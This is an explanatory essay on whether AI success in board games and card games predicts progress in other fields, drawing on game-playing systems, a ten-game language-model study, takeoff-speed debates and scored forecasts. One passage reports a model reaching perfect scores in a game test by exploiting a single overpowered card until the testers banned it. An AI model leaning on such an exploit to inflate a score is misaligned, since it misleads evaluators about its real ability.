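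The underlying method, search combined with an evaluation function, was more general. Schaeffer had worked on computer chess before he started Chinook in 1989, and he believed that the methods needed to build a world-class draughts program already existed. Within a year, Chinook had earned the right to play for the human championship. The same techniques often worked in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board, but in Go they produced only amateur-level programs. A forecast based on the method's success in chess would have been right about draughts but too optimistic about Go.

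AlphaZero was a much stronger test of generality. In 2017 DeepMind used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go through self-play, starting with only the rules. The algorithm uses a network to search ahead, then trains the network on the better moves the search finds. This works without grandmasters' openings or a hand-made evaluation, so researchers could apply it to a new board game with far less work than Deep Blue's team had needed.

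But what AlphaZero learned in one game did not help it in another, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each. Rigaux and Kashima point out in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* that a network of this type trained on a 19-by-19 Go board can't even play on a 13-by-13 board. A strong result in chess was evidence that the method would work in shogi, even though the chess network had learned nothing about shogi.

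AlphaGo's style of training also fails in a category of games, some of them very simple, according to a paper in the journal *Machine Learning* described in the news report *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*. AlphaZero's success in three hard games therefore did not guarantee that it would succeed in every easier one.

### Why Stratego needed a new network

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The leading poker programs had relied on methods that need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which made those methods unusable in Stratego.

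Stratego's hidden pieces cause two problems for AlphaZero's method. First, a chess program can search ahead from the position on the board, but a Stratego program can't tell which position it is in. Second, the value of a move depends on what the player would have done with different pieces. Advancing a weak piece boldly is a good bluff only if the player sometimes advances a strong piece the same way. If the player bluffs too often, the opponent should start attacking, which makes bluffing worse, and so on. Programs that learn from self-play can cycle through these strategies without becoming stronger.

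DeepMind's DeepNash, introduced in 2022, learned Stratego through self-play but did not search ahead before moving. It played at a high level against experts online, but Sokota and colleagues judge that the best humans were still better. DeepNash trained for two to three months on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica. The researchers who built its successor, Ataraxos, estimate that this training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

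Ataraxos brought search back by adding a second kind of network, called a belief network, which estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues trained it on games that Ataraxos had played against itself, where the true identities were known. Before each move, the program does the following:

1. The belief network proposes many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, based on what the opponent has done so far.
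2. The program tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 moves, with its main network choosing for both sides.
3. It estimates who is winning at the end of each line and averages the results for each candidate.
4. It shifts its move probabilities towards the candidates that did well, then picks a move at random according to those probabilities.

The whole process took an average of 1.26 seconds per move. The random choice in the last step keeps the program unpredictable.

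Sokota and colleagues also changed the training to stop the program from cycling through the same strategies. At first they kept it close to random play while making large changes to its strategy, and later they loosened this restraint and made smaller changes. Another network learned how to arrange the pieces before the game. Ataraxos then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

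Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. Its compute cost about a five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's, and it used about a thirtieth as many self-play games. A forecaster who had assumed that beating the champion would take more than the millions spent on DeepNash would have been badly wrong, because it took a better method rather than more money.

Once researchers had these additions, the method spread quickly to other games. In the same study, Sokota and colleagues report that versions of Ataraxos beat three former world champions at Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces per side, and set new records for programs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Another version beat the leading programs for *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. They expect the approach to work in other problems with hidden information if someone can build a fast and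 accurate simulator.

A method carries over best between games that share the features it depends on. AlphaZero requires the exact position and a way to simulate what happens next. Chess, shogi and Go meet both conditions, so success in one was good evidence about the others. Stratego doesn't meet the first because players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, and researchers took about eight more years to develop a method that works without it.

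### Language models in ten games

Language models allow a more direct test of whether skill carries over, because the same network plays every game. In November 2026 Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle completed a large study of this kind, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), in which 39 models from four companies played 147,015 matches in ten games. The researchers rated the models separately in each game, then calculated an overall rating that weighted every game equally.

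Each game's ratings start at zero for the weakest model, so they are not on the human scale. Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating of 1,648 means that it is 1,648 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, not that it plays like an average club player. The gap between the weakest and strongest models also varies by game, from 317 points in Bargaining to 1,648 in chess, so a gain of 100 points doesn't mean the same improvement in both.

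A model's chess rank predicts its overall rank fairly well, but there are large exceptions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth in chess and about seventeenth overall. It is fifth in Dark Hex, a version of Hex in which players can't see each other's stones, but last among the 28 models that played poker.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the study's first release, at 247 and 243. Claude Opus 5 won 54 games against GPT-5.6 Sol, drew 1 and lost 13 across draughts, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action. But it lost all eight of their chess games, lost at poker by 118 matches to 82, and did worse in Bargaining. Their overall ratings would have suggested close results in every game, and chess would have been an especially bad guide to the other board games.

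Readers can use the per-game ratings in the study's appendix to calculate how closely the models' ranking in chess matches their ranking in each other game. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Game | What players do | Rank correlation with chess |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of a board with hidden stones | 0.82 |
| Word Association | Give and interpret one-word clues | 0.79 |
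| Four in a Row | Drop discs to line up four | 0.76 |
| Coin Game | Collect coins with a silent partner | 0.72 |
| Draughts | Capture the opponent's pieces | 0.66 |
| Lines of Action | Bring their own pieces together in one group | 0.63 |
| Bargaining | Agree on how to divide items | 0.62 |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw lines to complete squares | 0.43 |
| Poker | Bet on hidden cards | 0.34 |

All nine correlations are positive, so skill at chess is some evidence of skill at every other game. The correlation between chess and draughts is 0.66, which means the better of two models at chess will also be better at draughts roughly three times in four. The correlation between chess and poker is 0.34, so the better chess model will also be better at poker only about six times in ten.

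Similar games do not have the highest correlations. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate the skills each game requires. By those ratings, draughts is very close to chess and Word Association is the least like it, yet chess predicts the order of models in Word Association better than in draughts. This is partly because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much better at most board games than at chess, have no rating in Word Association. Leaving them out of the draughts comparison as well raises the correlation between chess and draughts to 0.71, still below the 0.79 between chess and Word Association.

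Two of the lowest figures call for some caution. The poker results leave out several of the newest and strongest models, which makes the remaining ones harder to tell apart. In Dots and Boxes, Gemini 4 Carbon finished last even though it was first overall and first or second in all eight of its other games. Plomecka and colleagues do not explain this result, which could reflect a technical problem. Without that model, the correlation between chess and Dots and Boxes is 0.55.

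The positive correlations might also arise largely because newer models are better at everything. A closer test is whether a model that improves at chess from one version to the next also improves at other games. The table gives the change in rating for three such updates.

| Game | Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | +552 | +224 | +284 |
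| Draughts | +240 | +266 | −53 |
| Four in a Row | +211 | +243 | −145 |
| Dots and Boxes | +298 | +296 | +89 |
| Lines of Action | +462 | +431 | −214 |
| Dark Hex | +68 | +21 | −69 |
| Coin Game | +65 | −19 | −155 |
| Bargaining | +28 | +34 | +82 |

The first two models improved in nearly every game. Claude Opus 5.5 gained more in chess than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but became weaker in five of the other seven games. It wrote much less before each move than Claude Opus 5 did. This may explain the losses, although it also wrote less in chess and still improved. Three updates are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a large gain in chess can come with a loss in draughts.

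The overall ratings hide much of this variation. Plomecka and colleagues found that the gap between two models averages 235 points within a single game, but only 92 points on the overall scale, because strengths in some games cancel out weaknesses in others. A rising overall rating is good evidence that models are improving at games in general, but much weaker evidence that they are improving at any particular game.

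### Learning an unfamiliar game by practice

Most of the ten games are well known, so the models may have read about them or trained on them. A harder test is whether a model can get better at an unfamiliar game by playing it, as people do and as AlphaZero did over millions of games. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports such a test with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness.

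Each model received the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and played the same part of the game 10 or 30 times. Epoch AI encouraged the models to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their attempts would count. The best available models in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, barely improved with practice. They stayed far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

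The models made poor use of their practice. Mistakes in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a player who moves at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and kept making the same kind of mistake. They also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide later helped more.

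Newer models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but they were already better on their first attempt. The improvement came from the companies' training between versions, and Epoch AI found no sign that the models had become better at learning during play. It took this as evidence that the models were still limited by what they had trained on.

Three months later, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to an October update summarised on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Epoch AI then banned the card. Finding the card was a real success within the rules, but a score that depends on one card is weak evidence of how well the model would play a different game.

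## Whether game results predict progress in AI outside games

When a machine masters chess or Go, people want to know how soon AI will be able to do science, drive a car or run a company. Some have said that such a win brings general intelligence close, and others that it has no bearing on general intelligence.

### From chess to general intelligence

The hopeful answer rests on a short argument:

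1. Playing chess as well as the best humans requires general intelligence.
2. A machine now plays chess that well.
3. So machines have general intelligence, or soon will.

Newell and Simon came close to accepting the first premise. In their 1958 paper, they forecast a computer chess champion within ten years and claimed that machines could already think, learn and create. In a passage quoted in *The Logic Theorist and its children*, they expected machines to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". They expected the same research to produce a chess champion and a general problem solver, so success at one would have been evidence of progress toward the other.

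Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, held a stricter form of the premise. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence and moods, and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He believed general intelligence was a long way off, so he expected a chess champion program to be a long way off too.

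He believed this because Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, had persuaded him that experts choose moves by recognising familiar kinds of position. Hearst argued that programs without a general ability to see patterns and grasp abstract concepts would never match the best players.

Deep Blue proved the premise false by playing chess at the world champion's level while being unable to do anything else. Whether it was really stronger than Kasparov hardly matters, because home-computer programs passed his record rating nine years later and were just as narrow. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis considered the prediction disproved even before the 1997 match, because Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone but could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper,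 since Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, although that was no longer enough a year later.

Hofstadter gave up the premise that chess requires thought, but at first he kept his view of intelligence. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in February 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review, but he now believed that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as people can fly without flapping wings. In a later profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that Deep Blue's good chess revealed nothing about how people play.

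He was less dismissive in private. A comment in the forum thread *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of a 2014 meeting at Google, where Hofstadter told engineers he had been "dead wrong" about chess. The progress of chess programs in the 1980s and 1990s had first made him doubt that human-level AI was far away, and a program that imitated Chopin well enough to fool music professors had frightened him. In a 2023 interview discussed in the same thread, he said the human mind now seemed less mysterious than when he wrote the book.

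His first reaction was logically reasonable. If a narrow machine masters chess, chess does not require general intelligence, and the result gives no reason to think general intelligence is any easier to build. But he had been wrong about how far simple methods could go with enough computing power, and that error could affect his forecasts for other tasks.

### Whether a narrow win is uninformative

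In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) described commentators rushing to assure the public that Deep Blue's match had no bearing on the future of AI. McDermott, an AI researcher, had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best chess players. He agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, because it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

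However, McDermott rejected the popular argument that Deep Blue could not be intelligent because it searched blindly through millions of moves. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the brain's neurons presumably work that way too. He used the same comparison with flight as Hofstadter, but to make the opposite point. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

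McDermott also predicted steady, unglamorous progress with no big breakthroughs in sight. He described neural networks as one more technique that seemed to work some of the time. That was fair in 1997, but neural networks later became the basis of AlphaGo and language models. No one could have predicted this from the narrowness of the best 1997 AI systems alone.

Deep Blue gave researchers in other fields little they could use. McCarthy, who agreed with Kronrod that chess could have been for AI what the fruit fly was for genetics, complained that computer chess had become more of a sport than a way to do science. AlphaGo's method was much more general than Deep Blue's. It combined human examples, reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for the result) and search.

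Language models have since improved through similar methods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of their progress: pretraining on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more calculation before answering, and software that lets a model work as an agent. The first three have counterparts in AlphaGo. This overlap is evidence against the claim that a win in a narrow domain is uninformative, though it doesn't show that AlphaGo caused the later progress, since researchers had used all three ideas before AlphaGo. In 2016, AlphaGo was good evidence that this combination of methods could be very powerful, but it didn't show when the combination would work on mathematics or programming.

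### Three accounts of how AI advances

AlphaGo also reopened an argument about who would make the important advances. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that AI would develop gradually, as industry had. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected many people to improve many technologies over decades, with each technology helping to improve the next. He also expected AI developers to trade parts. When Yudkowsky pointed out that no AI companies did this, Hanson replied that they would start once the technology was better.

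After AlphaGo's first wins against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky claimed that events had matched his view, because one company, DeepMind, had jumped far ahead of everyone else with a big insight, even though it had published the recipe for its earlier version. DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs, and had used few of the refinements that made the best open-source programs strong. Its earlier Atari system had learned dozens of games with a single design, so DeepMind had no need to buy expertise on each game.

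This was a fair point against a trade in parts, but Yudkowsky gave too much credit to a single insight. Other groups were already using Monte Carlo tree search and the kind of network that accounted for about half of AlphaGo's lead. Its lead over other developers was also brief, since two other programs were beating a top professional by July 2017. Ideas had spread through published papers, without developers having to trade parts.

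In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that DeepMind could make so much progress in Go because hardly anyone had been paying for better Go programs. In his view, a new technology usually starts small and crude, and at that stage a clever idea can produce a large jump. If the technology proves valuable, more people work on it and find the easy improvements, and progress becomes smoother. He thought deep learning had already reached this later stage.

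Stratego fits this explanation well, since a small budget and a better method were enough to overtake the best player in a game that few researchers had worked on. Chess fits it less well, because chess programs improved smoothly for decades even though their market was tiny compared with the industries Christiano had in mind, such as semiconductors and cars. Steady competition among programmers may matter more than the amount of money.

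Yudkowsky doubted that investors would make AI progress gradual. He said financial markets were reacting late to trouble at the Chinese property company Evergrande that he had read about weeks before. He also compared advanced AI to the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which could suddenly do what earlier machines could not. Christiano replied that the aeroplane needed years of improvement before it mattered, and that the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars. He accepted that the bomb was among the most abrupt developments in history, but thought Yudkowsky expected something far more abrupt from AI.

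| | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of progress | Many developers building on and trading each other's work | A project with a key insight, scaled up quickly | Heavy investment across an industry |
| Pace | Gradual, over decades | Jumps that are hard to foresee | Fast but fairly smooth |
| Effect on the economy | Builds up slowly | Small until AI is very powerful | Large before AI is very powerful |

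Christiano expressed his view as a prediction that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year. He gave a faster transition about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on economic output beforehand, partly because regulators would hold back useful products such as self-driving cars. He made few predictions that anyone could check in the short term, as Christiano complained, so it is harder to say whether later events support him or Christiano.

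### How progress since 2021 bears on the dispute

One test is whether progress has been smooth. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model can complete with a 50% success rate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Companies spent far more on models during this period, but the trend shows no jump comparable to AlphaGo's, which favours Christiano's view.

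The economic evidence also favours Christiano. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, an early language model, had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a car that can drive itself in 99 percent of situations, which he considered almost worthless. But according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, so AI systems that still make mistakes can be worth a lot. That revenue is only around a tenth of one percent of world output, and Todd sees no large effect on growth or employment so far. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky could have expected that at this stage.

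Mathematics is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument that progress can look smooth on a measure chosen afterwards and still bring important results suddenly. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026, 28 years earlier than forecast. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

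However, no single project is far ahead of all the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and the study of ten games compared strong models from four companies. This is closer to the industry Christiano described than to the single dominant project Yudkowsky described.

The two disagree most about what will happen when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at this for a period before it becomes excellent. But he also said that if progress on this task were like AlphaZero's, it would happen extremely fast (Christiano and colleagues). AlphaGo can't show whether progress will follow that pattern, because Go was neglected in 2014, while AI research is now one of the most heavily funded activities in the world.

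### Chess ratings and an intelligence explosion

Chess has also served as evidence that AI will not improve itself explosively. The statistician I. J. Good had argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) countered with a graph showing that chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had grown exponentially.

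Suppose that designing machines is like chess, so that each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its ability as a designer. If I is intelligence and t is time, then

dI/dt = k·log(I)

where k is a constant. In the long run, I grows roughly as t·log(t), which is barely faster than a straight line. The post does not claim that machine design really is like this, but finds it very plausible and puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

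The weakness is in the choice of Elo as the natural measure of output, because Elo tracks the logarithm of the odds of winning. With 70 points per doubling of compute, the odds themselves grow as compute to the power 0.58. If odds are the right measure of a designer's ability, the equation becomes

dI/dt = k·I^a

with a = 0.58. Intelligence then grows roughly as t^2.4, much faster than a straight line but still without an explosion. In Jones's experiment with Hex, the corresponding power was 1.275. For any power above 1, this equation gives growth that keeps accelerating and reaches infinity in a finite time. Nothing real can do that, so some other limit would have to stop it, but growth could be explosive until then.

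Chess ratings can therefore support either conclusion, depending on which measure matters for designing machines. METR's trend has the same problem. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that each doubling of the time horizon multiplies a model's odds of completing a given task by about 1.8, the same change in odds as a gain of 104 Elo points. A doubling every seven months therefore equals about 180 points a year, close to the rate in Go before AlphaGo. METR's exponential trend would be a straight line, like the one in chess, if it were plotted in Elo points.

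The post is right that Good had no grounds for "unquestionably". But to find out whether returns diminish in AI research, we would have to measure how much the research speeds up when the AI doing it improves, and chess ratings contain no information about that.

### Scored forecasts of games and other tasks

The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate a set of forecasts was. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

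In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked their answers in February 2023. It judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, while the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected each task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each task sooner by the same factor.

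Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, calculated a score of 0.22 for his own predictions. His published sum includes a minor forecast that he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. Both reviews give enough detail to score the forecasts about games separately. The table counts Labyrinth, a virtual maze environment, as a game.

| Forecasts | Score for games | Score for everything else |
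|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: 7 games, 25 other tasks | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Brundage for 2017: 8 on games, 3 others | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Forecasts in the survey scored better on games than on other tasks, but much of the difference comes from how few of the game milestones happened. Only one of the seven did, winning the World Series of Poker, and it is easy to score well on events that mostly don't happen. A forecaster who gave every game milestone a probability of one in seven and every other milestone nine in 25, the shares that actually happened, would have scored 0.12 on games and 0.23 on the rest. The researchers did no better than that overall.

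Rethink Priorities found that AI had progressed more slowly than forecasters expected in games and robotics, and faster in writing text and code. By early 2023, AI could write good Python code and answer open-ended questions, but it still could not beat the best human players at Angry Birds. Anyone who expected AI to master every video game before it could write software would have been wrong.

These scores depend on a few difficult judgements. When Rethink Priorities changed its mind about whether AI could explain its own play in a game, the overall score went from 0.19 to 0.21. A reader of the review also pointed out that a similar survey in 2022 did much worse. Researchers in that survey thought some tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them within months. The reader suspected that the first group of researchers had been lucky.

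Brundage's best forecasts extended a measured trend. He predicted that the median score across Atari games would end 2017 between 300 and 500 percent of the human level, and it reached 434 percent. He also made forecasts for speech recognition and for transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to another. He based these on the views of optimistic experts or on how fashionable the field was, and both were wrong. But he was also wrong about two games, StarCraft and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so having data to extrapolate seems to have mattered more than whether the task was a game.

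Even the successful forecasts of the best Atari results depended, as with AlphaGo, on how much somebody would spend on compute. The program that reached 434 percent used far more compute than earlier ones, and the best result with a similar amount to those was 223 percent. If Brundage had forecast progress at equal compute, three of his Atari forecasts would have failed and his score for games would have been 0.31.

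### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Todd compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. The table includes two of his own forecasts, for a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) and one of competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro). The last row comes from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared that scenario with what happened.

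| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
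| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | AI 2027 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026 as more data came in. But even this scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

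Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Epoch AI had found that AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. Todd couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Chess forecasters faced the same problem in 2008, when a jump in ratings turned out to be temporary. A forecaster who had learned from that case to distrust sudden improvements would have been wrong this time.

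His other mistake was to treat equal percentage-point gains as equally hard. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. Both roughly double the odds of success, whereas going from 10 to 12 percent raises them by less than a quarter. FrontierMath scores rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026, a gain of about 550 points by the Elo formula. That is nearly as much as AlphaGo gained between its two famous matches.

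Together, these reviews give only weak evidence that progress in games is easier to forecast than progress in other domains. Game forecasters have often had long records and clear results to work from, which helps as long as the rate of progress stays the same. Forecasters of mathematics and programming in 2025 also had records, but the rate had recently changed.

### Rates of progress in other fields

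If AI improved at the same rate in every field, a forecaster could measure the trend in one and apply it to the rest. METR tested this premise in July 2025 by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
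| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differed widely. On practice problems for AIME, an American mathematics contest, the time horizon doubled about every three months. If that rate lasted five years, the horizon would double 20 times, growing about a million-fold. The horizon for self-driving would double three times in the same period, growing eightfold. Applying the rate for contest mathematics to self-driving cars would therefore greatly overestimate their progress.

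Computer use is a more encouraging case. A time horizon 50 times shorter than programming's is between five and six doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling. A forecaster could have expected computer use to follow the same path as programming two years later. That forecast works only if the gap has no special cause. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of the failures examined in the paper that introduced OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, and fixing that problem might close the gap much sooner.

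The estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks lacked full records of how long people took, so METR had to estimate the times, and because some horizons extend beyond the longest tasks tested. The measure also makes sense only where longer tasks are harder. METR left video understanding out of its main comparison because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and still answered 67 percent correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

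Even a reliable trend on one kind of task does not show how capable AI is in general. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, where people typically needed under two minutes per task and succeeded about 73 percent of the time, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40 percent. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR likewise expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

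### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

All these trends start from tasks that AI could already do to some extent. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the better method for such tasks but fails for tasks that AI can't do at all or does very poorly. A benchmark score near zero gives hardly any information about when the score will start to rise.

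Most of Erdil's examples are forecasts that imagined a better version of the AI of the day. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to remain limited to problems that a programmer could specify with rules. Economists later described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, shortly before it began to generate text and images. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a magazine table of what AI could do at the time, which did not include programming or mathematics.

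In Erdil's view, the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024 when he estimated that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7 percent in ten years. In rough terms, Acemoglu calculated that 20 percent of work was exposed to language models and 23 percent of that was worth automating, which left modest savings on 4.6 percent of work. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models, but not for AI that learns to do new kinds of work.

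For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil would start from the human brain. It performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person lives about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a network for any mental task a person can do. The largest AI systems passed that figure in about 2023. They still lack an algorithm that learns as well as the brain, and Erdil puts an upper limit of 10^45 operations on the search for one, based on how much useful computation evolution could have done.

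Erdil estimates that developers have already used up to 10^30 operations, which leaves 15 factors of ten before 10^45. If compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of them. If the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up in each of the 15, the chance of finding it by then is 3/15, or 20 percent. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher than 10 percent because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The calculation mainly shows that human-level AI by 2030 is not absurd. It is too sensitive to its assumptions to give a useful date.

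The approach does better at predicting which tasks AI will master first. Evolution had a very long time to improve human perception and movement but very little to improve scientific reasoning, so Erdil expected machines to match human reasoning more easily. AI has since improved at mathematics much faster than almost anyone forecast, while self-driving was the slowest field to improve in METR's comparison.

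But Erdil's division between tasks that AI can and can't do doesn't explain every error. AI could already solve some FrontierMath problems when Todd made his forecast in August 2025, and the date he predicted was still more than three years too late. A forecaster who extends a trend can still be wrong if its rate changes.

Like mathematics and programming, chess and Go are recent inventions that evolution never prepared people for. In all four, a computer can often check the result easily, so a program can practise and learn from its successes. Success in games is therefore better evidence about such fields than about work where good results are slow or hard to judge. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its benchmarks cover hardly any of the key skills of either.
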